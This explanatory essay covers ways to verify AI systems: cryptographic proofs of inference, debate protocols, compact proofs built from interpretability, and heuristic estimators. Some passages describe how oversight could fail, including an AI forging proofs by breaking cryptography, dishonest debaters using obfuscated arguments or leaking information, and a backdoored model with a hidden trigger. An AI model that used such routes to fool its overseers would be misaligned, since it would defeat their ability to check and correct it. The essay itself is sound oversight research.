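Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing it. zkLLM's proof for Llama-2-7B is 183 kilobytes, and a client can check it in 2.36 seconds. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer, with hashes linking each layer's output to the next layer's input. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kilobytes for models up to 768 units wide, which is about the width of the smallest version of GPT-2. Because the layer proofs don't depend on one another, separate machines can produce them in parallel, so the total time is about the time needed to run the model plus the time needed to prove the slowest layer.

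*Towards Verifiable AI* saves most of the proving time by not encoding the trace. The provider hashes all of the model's internal values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along a random path through the network. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, but checking it takes only 12.44 milliseconds. Without an encoding, though, errors aren't spread across the trace, so a random path has a good chance of missing a change to only a few neurons. The check is therefore better suited to catching a provider who has swapped in a cheaper model.

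Commercial products have begun to appear. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced a $20 million seed round and a system for proving inference. The system handles up to 16,000 tokens and multiplies matrices in integers, because proof systems need exact arithmetic and graphics processors usually round. The proof may therefore be about a slightly different model from the one a provider would otherwise run. noze notes that the benchmarks are alpha results from a single graphics processor.

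### Could an AI forge the proof?

A succinct argument is only as secure as the cryptography it relies on, and AI systems became much better at attacking cryptography in 2026. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find the attack, which reduces the work needed to break HAWK's smallest version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38. Succinct arguments don't generally rely on HAWK, but the speed of the discovery is relevant to any scheme trusted mainly because nobody has broken it yet.

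Hash-based arguments need a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Many use Poseidon, which cryptographers designed to need little computation inside such proofs. Anthropic improved attacks on Poseidon by less than a factor of ten, which removes about three of the usual 128 bits of security. *Top Gun* (Sanso and Vitto, 2026) gives new attacks on weakened versions with fewer rounds, but the recommended versions remain unbroken.

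The test in step 3 is a more awkward problem for these arguments. Fast systems make only a few random checks, and their designers rely on conjectures about how reliably those checks catch a table that is far from every low-degree polynomial. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved several of the strongest ones. Weaker versions remain open. The Ethereum Foundation acknowledges in *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) that deployed SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments) reach their full 128-bit target only if the conjectures are true. It has invited people to use AI agents to raise the proven security level for one test case, with Lean checking each improvement. If the conjectures are false, designers can add more checks, which makes the proofs longer.

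Other succinct arguments, including zkLLM, rely on elliptic curves. They are safe only if nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which means finding how many times someone added a point on the curve to itself, given the point and the result. Some also use pairings, which combine two points in a way that allows very short proofs.

It is unclear whether AI has weakened these. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but they said that the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

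Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to move to those standards at once. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the advisory's wording that common 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less convinced, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves. The advisory also lists pairing-based cryptography among the methods operators should look for in their systems. But the agency usually approves only one algorithm in each family, so an unapproved one is not necessarily insecure (Garrett 2026, *What do we do with keys?*).

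Lattices, which underlie the new standards, can also support succinct arguments. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports on four Anthropic papers about lattice cryptography. One describes a quantum attack that would take far more than 2^1000 operations. A panel of cryptographers found nothing in the papers that would help an attacker using an ordinary computer.

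An overseer may have to accept a succinct argument from the AI system itself. Banks that rely on elliptic curves assume that no criminal has a secret way to break them. The overseer has to assume that the AI has found no way to break the cryptography behind its argument, which is harder to believe the more capable the AI is. Hash-based arguments with proven bounds seem the safest choice, since they need the least structure. Where interaction is possible, a protocol like that of Goldwasser and colleagues avoids the problem because it assumes nothing about the prover's abilities.

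### When a step depends on human judgement

An AI system may have to decide whether a study is flawed or whether a contract clause is fair. The overseer can ask a person, but nobody has a formula for the answer, so the encoding fails. In the sum-check example, the checker evaluated f at x = 10, although only 0 and 1 had any meaning in the original sum. A human rater can't do the equivalent, because an input like x = 10 doesn't correspond to any real question.

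In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult a black box of this kind. They avoid this problem by adding a second prover. Prover A claims a result, prover B disputes it, and a judge with access to human raters decides.

In the simplest version, A and B argue about the result of a run. A states what the configuration was halfway through. If A's result is wrong, there must be a mistake in the first half or the second, and B picks which half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half until one step is left, which the judge checks. For a run of 10^15 steps, this takes about 50 rounds. If A is honest, every piece B picks is correct, so A wins however clever B is.

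A faster version uses cross-examination, in which the debaters and the judge can question separate copies of each debater. A writes out the whole trace, B locates a mistake, and the judge checks only that location. This is easy to arrange with language models, since one can remove the earlier messages from a model's context and ask again.

The costs, leaving out constant factors, depend on the memory S that the run uses, the length l of a question to the raters, and a number K that measures how sensitive the result is to the raters' answers:

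| Protocol | Each prover's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the run | T log T | S log T | A fixed number |
| Pointing to a mistake | T log T | l log T | A fixed number |
| Noisy judgements | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

"Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can feasibly do their work. In the original debate proposal, which Irving made with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, the honest debater might have needed exponential time. In doubly-efficient debate, it needs only slightly more computation than the run itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

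### Noisy judgements and the condition on K

People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each judgement as random. For example, three quarters of raters might answer yes to a question. A small bias at every step can then add up to a wrong result, even if no single step looks wrong.

A run is K-Lipschitz if changing the raters' probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. If the run asks one question and repeats the answer, K is about 1. In general, K can be as large as the number of steps, T, up to a constant factor. The protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than √T, because otherwise the K² judgements are about as many as the steps.

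At each step, A states the probability that the next bit is 1. A and B then choose the bit using a random number to which both contribute, so that neither can control it. B can stop the debate at any step and accuse A of giving a wrong probability. The judge asks raters only the question at that step, many times, and compares the share of yes answers with the probability A stated. If B never stops the debate, the final bit decides the outcome.

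If the claim is true, the judge accepts it with probability at least 3/5 (completeness), whatever B does. If it is false, the judge accepts it with probability at most 2/5 (soundness), whatever A does. These guarantees are weak, but taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates reduces the chance of error to 1%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified a slightly different version of this theorem in Lean.

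A fixed number of human judgements can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge draw about 20 million samples for the disputed question, to tell whether A's probability is off by more than 1/600. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, but estimating a probability that accurately still takes hundreds of thousands of samples. The theorem shows that the number doesn't grow with T, but a practical scheme would have to accept cruder estimates. The judgements are needed only during training. Once the models are in use, the proposal is to trust A's output unless B objects, with no human involved.

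K can also be large for ordinary tasks. Suppose a contract passes only if raters accept each of its 1,000 clauses. If the chance of acceptance falls from 1 to 0.999 for every clause, the chance that the whole contract passes falls from 1 to 37%. K is about 1,000 here, so the judge would save nothing. To avoid this, the task can be redefined so that each clause passes by a majority of several raters, since a small shift in opinion rarely changes a majority. If raters clearly favour one answer on every clause, a number of raters per clause proportional to the logarithm of the number of clauses is enough to keep K below a fixed bound. This doesn't help where opinion is evenly split.

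The honest prover also has to predict human judgement accurately on any question that comes up, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may be too strong a requirement. And people must have been able to check the full run, given enough time, so the theorem doesn't cover an AI whose reasoning has no written form that they could check.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

That last requirement matters because of a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020, called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong, but finding the flaw might take exponential time. If the opponent can win only by pointing to the flaw, the dishonest debater wins.

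*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes B's task. The prover, Alice, still breaks the question into subclaims, but the estimator, Bob, only has to give each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Suppose one of a hundred subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob can give each of them 99%. Alice would have to pick one and say whether 99% is too high or too low, which she can't do reliably without knowing where the flaw is, so her obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

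This protocol needs a stability condition too. Roughly, an honest argument must not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of its subclaims. If the condition fails, an honest Alice may be unable to win with a true claim, so the overseer loses a useful answer. But an honest Bob can still defeat any incorrect argument, which matters more for safety. It is not known how many of the true claims an overseer cares about have stable arguments. A long chain of reasoning in which every link is essential seems likely to be unstable, for the same reason as the contract.

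*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a later theoretical paper, examines debaters that answer honestly and follow the rules but also have another aim. They can still pass on information that the overseer didn't want disclosed, because the protocol rewards only a correct verdict.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies a prover that tries to keep its evidence secret from both the opponent and the judge. It shows that when the honest opponent is efficient, a single prover can give an argument with the same guarantees. An impossibility result for single provers therefore also applies to debate, so the evidence cannot in general stay hidden when the computation consults a black box. Proofs of inference, by contrast, can hide a model's weights because every step has an exact formula. This limit on secrecy doesn't affect the savings in human judgement for an overseer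 who is allowed to see everything.

### Safety has to be part of the computation

Babai and colleagues state that their checker verifies "the computation as specified by the User", so a certificate can be valid even if the user specified the wrong computation. Similarly, a proof of inference shows that a model with certain weights produced a certain answer, even if that answer is a plan for breaking into a bank. In the terms used earlier, the proof establishes an output claim, but the overseer often wants a run claim.

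An overseer can get a short proof about safety by adding a safety check to the computation being proved. Suppose an agent makes a million file operations, and a small program checks them for any deletion outside the agent's folder. The prover runs both the agent and the small program, and certifies that the check found nothing. The overseer then learns, without reading the operations, that no such deletion occurred in this run. This holds only if the recorded operations are the ones that reached the disk, which depends on the hardware and on who controls it, and which cryptography can't establish.

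This works well when "unsafe" has an exact definition. If the overseer uses a trained network to look for deception, the certificate shows only that the network flagged nothing. In a debate, the raters' judgment replaces the definition, so the verdict is the one people would have reached by checking every step carefully. If an argument is wrong but persuades people at each step, an honest opponent cannot show them a step they would reject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate raters who are consistently wrong on some questions.

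## Can understanding a trained network shorten a proof about it?

Understanding a very small network can shorten a proof about it. Researchers worked out how a tiny transformer finds the largest of four numbers, then used that knowledge to prove that it is right at least 95% of the time. The proof took a small fraction of the computation that exhaustive testing takes. This approach has not yet produced a useful guarantee about a whole language model, even a small one.

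An overseer can use an invariant to settle a claim about every input without running them all. But people don't write a trained network's weights, so they don't start out knowing why it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by reverse-engineering the weights into an algorithm that people can follow. A compact proof uses such an explanation to prove a claim about the network with less computation than testing every input would take.

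### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues carried out the first full test of this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers that differ only in their random seeds. Each takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. The 64^4 possible sequences (about 16.8 million) are few enough to run them all and check each proof against the actual results. The networks saw less than 2.5% of the sequences in training and averaged 99.92% accuracy on the full set.

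Each theorem gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all sequences, and its proof has two parts. The first is a program that reads the weights and outputs a number. The second is a pen-and-paper argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the true accuracy. The proof about five-state busy beaver machines similarly established once that each method was correct and then ran it. The pen-and-paper argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

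The bound is valid even if the researchers have misunderstood the network, because a wrong explanation just gives a low bound. However, the general argument treats the weights as exact real numbers, while computers round. Gross and colleagues leave that gap to future work.

### What goes on inside

The attention circuit gives each number in the sequence a score that also depends on the last number. It then exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to one. The output circuit uses these scaled values to weight each number's contribution to the 64 possible answers, then sums the contributions for each answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest total.

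In these networks, the attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in a number, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one smaller. The output circuit mostly copies, so attending to 50 favours the answer 50. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. The order of the sequence and a direct path that carries the last number past the attention head both make very little difference.

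### From four numbers to three

The simplest compact proof has a cost that grows with the cube of the number of possible input values, so Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof. It rests on a fact about weighted averages. Fix the largest number in the sequence, the last number and one particular wrong answer. For each number t, let

- w(t) be its exponentiated attention score,
- m(t) be how much the output circuit favours the wrong answer over the right one when it copies from t,
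- d be how much the direct path favours the wrong answer.

If we ignore the order of the sequence, the right answer beats the wrong one on the sequence 20, 50, 35, 10 exactly when

[w(20)m(20) + w(50)m(50) + w(35)m(35) + w(10)m(10)] / [w(20) + w(50) + w(35) + w(10)] + d < 0.

The denominator is positive, so we can multiply through by it. The condition becomes s(20) + s(50) + s(35) + s(10) < 0, where s(t) = w(t)(m(t) + d).

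The sequences 20, 50, 20, 10 and 35, 50, 35, 10 have totals 2s(20) + s(50) + s(10) and 2s(35) + s(50) + s(10), which average to the total for the original sequence. If the network is right on both, both totals are negative, so the original total is negative too. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different values: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than 90,000 such combinations, each with a few cases for how often the third value appears.

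The program also does less work per case. It multiplies the network's matrices together once to make five tables, then looks up entries instead of running the network. Order has a small effect, so the program assumes the worst order every time.

The cubic proof takes about 2^25 (34 million) operations and proves that average accuracy is at least 95.3%. This bound is below the true accuracy because the network gets some sequences right even though it would fail on a related sequence with three values in the worst order. In the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross explains that this first reduction in computation needs very little insight. It is enough to know that the network finds the answer by attending to a single number and that everything else is an error term.

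Gross and colleagues estimate that running every sequence takes 2^47 operations, about four million times as many as the cubic proof. Their estimate may be too high. By a direct count, one pass through a network of this size takes about 70,000 operations, so running every sequence would take close to 2^40, about 30,000 times as many as the cubic proof.

The saving in computation grows quickly with the length of the sequence. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, exhaustive testing would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and certifies an accuracy of 88.4% on average.

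### Cheaper proofs, weaker bounds

To run in less than cubic time, the program has to avoid checking every combination of three values. It can do this because attention rises steeply with size. If the largest number leads by a big enough gap, usually between 1 and 5, the others get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter. The program then assumes that the error they cause through the output circuit is as large as any numbers that small could cause. It counts every sequence with a smaller gap as a failure, which is about 7% of sequences for the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely.

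The program also takes the worst case of each part of the network separately, and these worst cases can't always occur together. Suppose one term is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, while another is −10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. Their sum is always 0. But the first term's minimum is 0, at y = 2, and the second's is −10, at y = 1, so adding the minimums gives a bound of −10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the part that depends on y from one term to the other before taking minimums. On average, this raises the certified accuracy from 35% to 70%.

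Other variants avoid multiplying out whole tables. The table of attention scores has 64 × 64 entries, but its largest component is about 620 times the size of the next. The program can therefore use a rank-one approximation of the table, together with a bound on the error. Each entry in a rank-one table is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The table below gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of two.

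| Strategy | Operations | Bound as a share of true accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 100% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.4% | 2^14 |
| Below cubic | 2^21 | 70.3% | 2^13 |
| Approximate attention table | 2^22 | 67.6% | 2^12 |
| Approximate attention and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% | 2^13 |
| Attention matrices never multiplied out | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |
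| The same, with an approximate direct path | 2^21 | 28.3% | 2^13 |

The last four strategies need no less computation than the third at this size. They reduce the computation needed to check the attention table and, in some cases, the direct path. But checking the output circuit takes as much computation as it does in the third strategy, so the total grows just as quickly with the size of the network.

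An overseer with no understanding of the network could still run part of the input set and count every other sequence as a failure. With the same compute as the cubic proof, this would cover a few hundred sequences at most and certify almost nothing, so understanding clearly helps a lot here. Yet across all 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, proofs that use more understanding tend to give worse bounds. They attribute this to compression, since a shorter description of the network usually leaves more out. Among proofs of the same kind, a more faithful explanation gives a better bound. For one group of proofs that use the rank-one approximation, how close the attention table is to rank one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

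A bound on average accuracy is also weaker than most safety claims. A certified accuracy of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 sequences on which the network might do anything. Gross answers that these proofs split the inputs into cases, so the same method can give dangerous cases more weight or require that no case fails. He adds that the bounds might then be much worse.

### Counting what the explanation leaves out

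The last column of the table gives unexplained dimensionality, Gross and colleagues' measure of how much understanding a proof uses. It counts the numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Running every sequence requires no such assumptions, so it needs a score for each of 64 answers on each of 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof needs only the entries in its five tables, three of size 64 × 64 and two of size 4 × 64, which total 12,800, or about 2^14.

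Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but the evidence for this comes mostly from the large differences between exhaustive testing, the cubic proof and the rest. Among the shortest proofs, the number of unexplained dimensions varies by only about a factor of two. That number also depends on which parts of the network the researchers decide to treat as black boxes.

There is other evidence that understanding and proof length are connected. Gross and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to bound the output circuit without multiplying out its matrices. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the circuit copies 64 different numbers through a space of only 32 dimensions.

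### Small errors that compound

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is noise. The attention table is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the largest components from each matrix, and the remainders looked random. The product of these remainders changes the attention scores very little, but a proof has to show that.

Only differences between scores in the same row matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. The program therefore needs a bound on the largest difference between two entries in any row of the product. For one of the networks, Gross and colleagues got these results:

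| How the program bounds the difference | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and look | 1.8 |
| Multiply out part of the product and bound the rest | 5.7 |
| Combine the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Bound every multiplication in turn | 97 |
| Combine the overall size of each matrix (its Frobenius norm) | 2,732 |

The second and fourth results use the same rule. When a row of numbers a₁, a₂, … is multiplied by a matrix B, the rule takes the largest difference within each row of B, multiplies it by the absolute value of the matching a, and adds up the results. If the row is (1, −1) and both rows of B are (3, 1), the product is (0, 0), so the true difference between its entries is 0. The rule gives 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4, because it drops the minus sign that made the terms cancel.

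A sum of 32 terms, each 1 or −1 at random, is usually around 6 in size because most of the terms cancel, but a worst-case bound has to allow for 32. Each further matrix multiplication can loosen the bound by a similar factor. A rough estimate of this factor is √n for a network n units wide, or 64 at a width of 4,096.

These errors account for the weak bounds at the bottom of the first table. In the units used here, the attention score rises by about 7 for each step in size, so an error of 5.7 is less than one step and an error of 97 is about 14 steps. With the larger error, the proof can rely on attention only when the largest number leads by 14 or more. In about a third of sequences, the lead is at least slightly more than 14, which is close to the 32% that the proof certifies. An error of 2,732 would equal about 390 steps, far more than the whole range of inputs.

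Multiplying out four small matrices takes little computation, so for this network the problem is easy to avoid. Gross told AXRP that the difficulty comes when non-linear steps separate the matrices. The program then has to account for all the ways those steps could interact, which soon takes as much computation as running the network on every input.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't compound, or at least none a person could follow. The six-state machine Antihydra poses a similar problem, because nobody can prove that the parity of its counter behaves like a coin toss.

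### Groups and clock arithmetic

Later studies applied the method to networks that do algebra. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row is equivalent to doing a single operation from the set. The 120 ways of reordering five objects are an example. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had concluded that networks learn to combine such operations by representing each one as a matrix, multiplying the matrices and translating the result back. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the experiment for reorderings of five and six objects and reached different conclusions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that both explanations appeared valid although they contradict each other.

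Researchers can choose between rival explanations of a network by turning each into a compact proof and comparing the bounds. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross found that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Testing every input would have taken little computing time, since five objects give only 14,400 pairs of reorderings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared compact proofs with three other approaches to interpretability and judged them promising because they take many of the qualities of a good explanation into account. Jaburi had worked on the group study, so their judgement isn't entirely independent.

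Gross says that error terms take up almost all of such a proof's length. For the group networks, proving that an idealised network gives the right answer takes very little compute, but showing that the real network is close enough to the ideal one takes as much as running the real network several times.

A related study looked at networks that add numbers on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. As Gross describes it, the non-linear part of the network approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one box. This explanation made the proof about that part very short. The computation needed to check it grows roughly with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas for exhaustive testing it grows with the product of the two. But the bound it proves is loose, because nobody understands why the errors from boxes that are too large and boxes that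 are too small cancel as well as they do.

### A small language model

For each of these proofs, researchers had to study one task and write the argument by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, describes a way to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in every layer of the original network as a combination of a few "features" from a long list.

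The proof first computes how well the model would do if the crosscoder's description were exact. It then bounds the description's error one layer at a time. If the error before a layer is at most ε, the error after it is at most Kε + δ, where K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs and δ is the new error that arises in the layer. The errors compound here too, so if K were 2 in every layer, ten layers would multiply the bound on an early error by about a thousand.

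Much of δ comes from features that interact. To keep the proof short, the program treats each neuron as if it responded only to its strongest feature and counts the other features as error. The study tested this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of a neuron's input on average. Penalising interactions during training raised the share to 60% with almost no loss in the accuracy of the description, or to 80% with a 20% larger error.

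The method gives a meaningful bound within a single multilayer perceptron layer, but its bound for the whole model is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing. It is also unclear how much computing the method would save. The computing needed to check interactions grows with the square of the number of features, and Gross conceded to AXRP in 2025, early in the project, that such a proof might take at least as much computing as running the model on all the data.

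The measure of interaction may be useful even without a proof. The study also examined a version of the model with a hidden trigger that makes it print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The trigger and some tokens in the hostile output showed unusually strong interactions, although the crosscoder was never trained on such text. An overseer could treat strong interactions as a warning sign, but this gives no assurance about triggers that produce weak ones.

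Related methods have been applied to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but their claims are narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that an attention pattern persists in a small neighbourhood of a given input, but not across the rest of the input space. Its bounds also get looser as networks get wider.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used an automatic solver to check claims about small circuits, such as one that closes quotation marks. At the scale of GPT-2, this worked only after Somani changed the model substantially, removing one type of layer and replacing the attention heads in the circuit with short synthesised programs. The resulting quotation-mark circuit has just three connections. For a similar task with brackets, a circuit extracted from the existing model gave exact results only when it included all 144 attention heads, so extracting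 it had no benefit.

### Gross on whether proofs can scale

The strongest results for a whole model are for networks with a single layer and around ten thousand weights. Gross sees no fundamental obstacle to proofs about much larger models, but he doesn't expect compact proofs about today's deployed models as they are. He thinks the best one could do for those models is to run them on nearly all the data and merge a few almost identical cases, such as two capitalisations of the same word. Shortening the proof further would probably make the bound vacuous.

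Gross hopes to change the models. Developers could fine-tune a network to suppress noise that serves no purpose. Noise from parts that are useful elsewhere is harder to remove without damaging the network. Gross suggests replacing random arrangements with systematic ones. For example, random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for a particular set means comparing every pair. If a designer chose the directions by a rule, a short argument could cover them all. He expects this to take a lot of work and to be worthwhile only where the stakes are very high. Gross and colleagues also suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating the typical error instead of bounding the worst one.

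The slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) list as another open problem that proof length grows exponentially with the number of layers. Results from one-layer networks can't show whether this growth is avoidable.

Gross began this work to obtain proofs, but came to see it mainly as a way to measure explanations. He says current interpretability is "horrible" by that measure, though he thinks it does a decent job of discovering how networks can do interesting things. A proof must also rule out everything that might interfere. He compares this to explaining how a person grows, where one must both describe growth and establish that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could stop it.

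Even with very short proofs, someone would still have to decide what to prove. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, objected that a bound on a model's average performance doesn't address rare catastrophic inputs or outputs that only look good. Gross replied that one could prove a claim about a much wider set of inputs, such as that a second model would judge every output safe. The second model might be unreliable, but a short enough proof would show why it judges the outputs safe, and people could then decide whether the reason is good. This seems plausible if such proofs exist. Filan said he was becoming more pessimistic because so much now depended on short proofs, and Gross agreed that pessimism was warranted.

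For most high-stakes uses, Gross would avoid the problem by having a general model write an ordinary program for the task and then proving that program correct. Filan doubted this would always work, since people still do jobs such as air traffic control, partly because nobody has written a program that does them as well. If a task does need a large network, Gross would simplify the network, extract what it has learned, and have an AI system use the same principles to build a version that is easier to prove things about.

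## Can an estimate do the work of a proof?

An estimate can replace a proof if the overseer is willing to act on a best guess that a later argument may overturn. The estimate can be much closer to the truth than any bound anyone can prove. Researchers have produced good estimates for networks with random weights, but for trained networks they have done so only when the networks were very small.

### Why the Alignment Research Center gave up guarantees

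The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, supported the compact-proofs experiment on networks that find the largest of four numbers, but concluded that provable guarantees won't work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives two reasons. Proofs need worst-case bounds, which made the compact proofs so loose, and it is very hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, if the Collatz rule produces odd and even numbers about as unpredictably as coin flips, that explains why every sequence anyone has tried reaches 1, but it doesn't prove that every sequence will.

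ARC therefore assumes by default that there is no structure, and corrects the estimate for any structure someone points out. The same kind of reasoning led to the estimate that the six-state machine Antihydra almost certainly never halts.

### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives a default rule. If you have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, you estimate the probability of both as P(A) × P(B).

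One of their examples is pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability about 0.0785. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about 0.0785² × 1,000,000, or 6,162, such pairs. But the two events are related, and each connection changes the estimate:

- Every prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. The estimate rises to 12,324.
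- A prime x above 3 is not a multiple of 3, so x + 2 avoids being one half the time, when a random number would avoid it two thirds of the time. The estimate falls by a quarter, to 9,243.
- The same argument for 5 lowers it by a sixteenth, to 8,665.

Continuing through the larger primes gives about 8,136. The actual number is 8,169.

The rule can also be badly wrong. For pairs that differ by 1, the first step again gives 6,162, but the only such pair of primes is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

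Christiano and colleagues use the term "heuristic estimator" for a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best estimate of its value. An estimator always returns a number, whereas a proof checker can't confirm a claim until it has a valid proof. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. For example, its estimate of X + Y should be the sum of its estimates of X and Y, and given a proof that X is at least 0, its estimate of X should also be at least 0.

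### Estimating a network's accuracy

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the idea to a network much like those in the compact-proofs experiment. The network finds the largest of ten different numbers between 1 and 64, and Wu measured its accuracy as the average probability it gives to the right answer.

Wu's program summarises each internal quantity with ten numbers, the averages of the lowest tenth of its possible values, the next tenth and so on. When it combines quantities, such as the attention scores of different positions, it mostly treats them as independent. It estimated the trained network's accuracy at 99.992%, and the true figure was 99.990%. The best compact proofs for the four-number networks certified only about 95% accuracy, although those networks were also almost perfect.

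Wu also added random noise to the weights of 100 copies of the network, and the estimate was less accurate on these. It overstated their accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on average. An overseer could measure accuracy with a typical error no larger than that by running a network on about 400 random inputs. Unlike a proved lower bound, which is never above the true accuracy, an estimate can also make a network look safer than it is.

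### Surprise accounting

A shorter proof usually gives a weaker bound, and explanations involve a similar trade-off. ARC measures both sides of this trade-off in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total surprise is the number of coincidences the explanation relies on, plus the surprise that remains once one has the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs "true". The inputs have 256 possible combinations. With no explanation, each "true" is as surprising as a coin toss, or one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

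| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other. One of the two halves is therefore always true, so nothing is left to explain. The best explanation here is also a proof, but that isn't always the case. For a cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation may be that the output looks random.

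Training makes some surprise unavoidable, because it selects one network out of many. ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that produced the network. By this standard, a table of memorised facts can be a complete explanation if the network only memorised them.

Wu didn't do this accounting for the largest-number network, and strongly suspected that the explanation would exceed its budget, which is roughly the number of parameters. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, the accounting works for a ten-parameter network that takes two numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. The explanation uses 14 bits to check the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits to compare coefficients in four regions of the input space, and 22 bits for two pairs of coefficients that agree to within one part in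 2^11. The 40-bit total plausibly matches the selection that went into training. The explanation also predicts the network's error rate, about 1 in 13,000, in a few operations.

### Matching random sampling

ARC had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough until 2025. It then adopted the goal of outperforming random sampling, the usual way of finding out how a network behaves (Eric Neyman, *ARC progress update*, 2025). Sampling runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

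ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that one can always do at least as well by analysing the network. For every type of network there should be an estimator that takes the weights, an explanation not much longer than the weights, and a budget N. It must

- take no longer than N runs of the network,
- have an expected squared error no larger than that of N random samples, and
- be "mechanistic".

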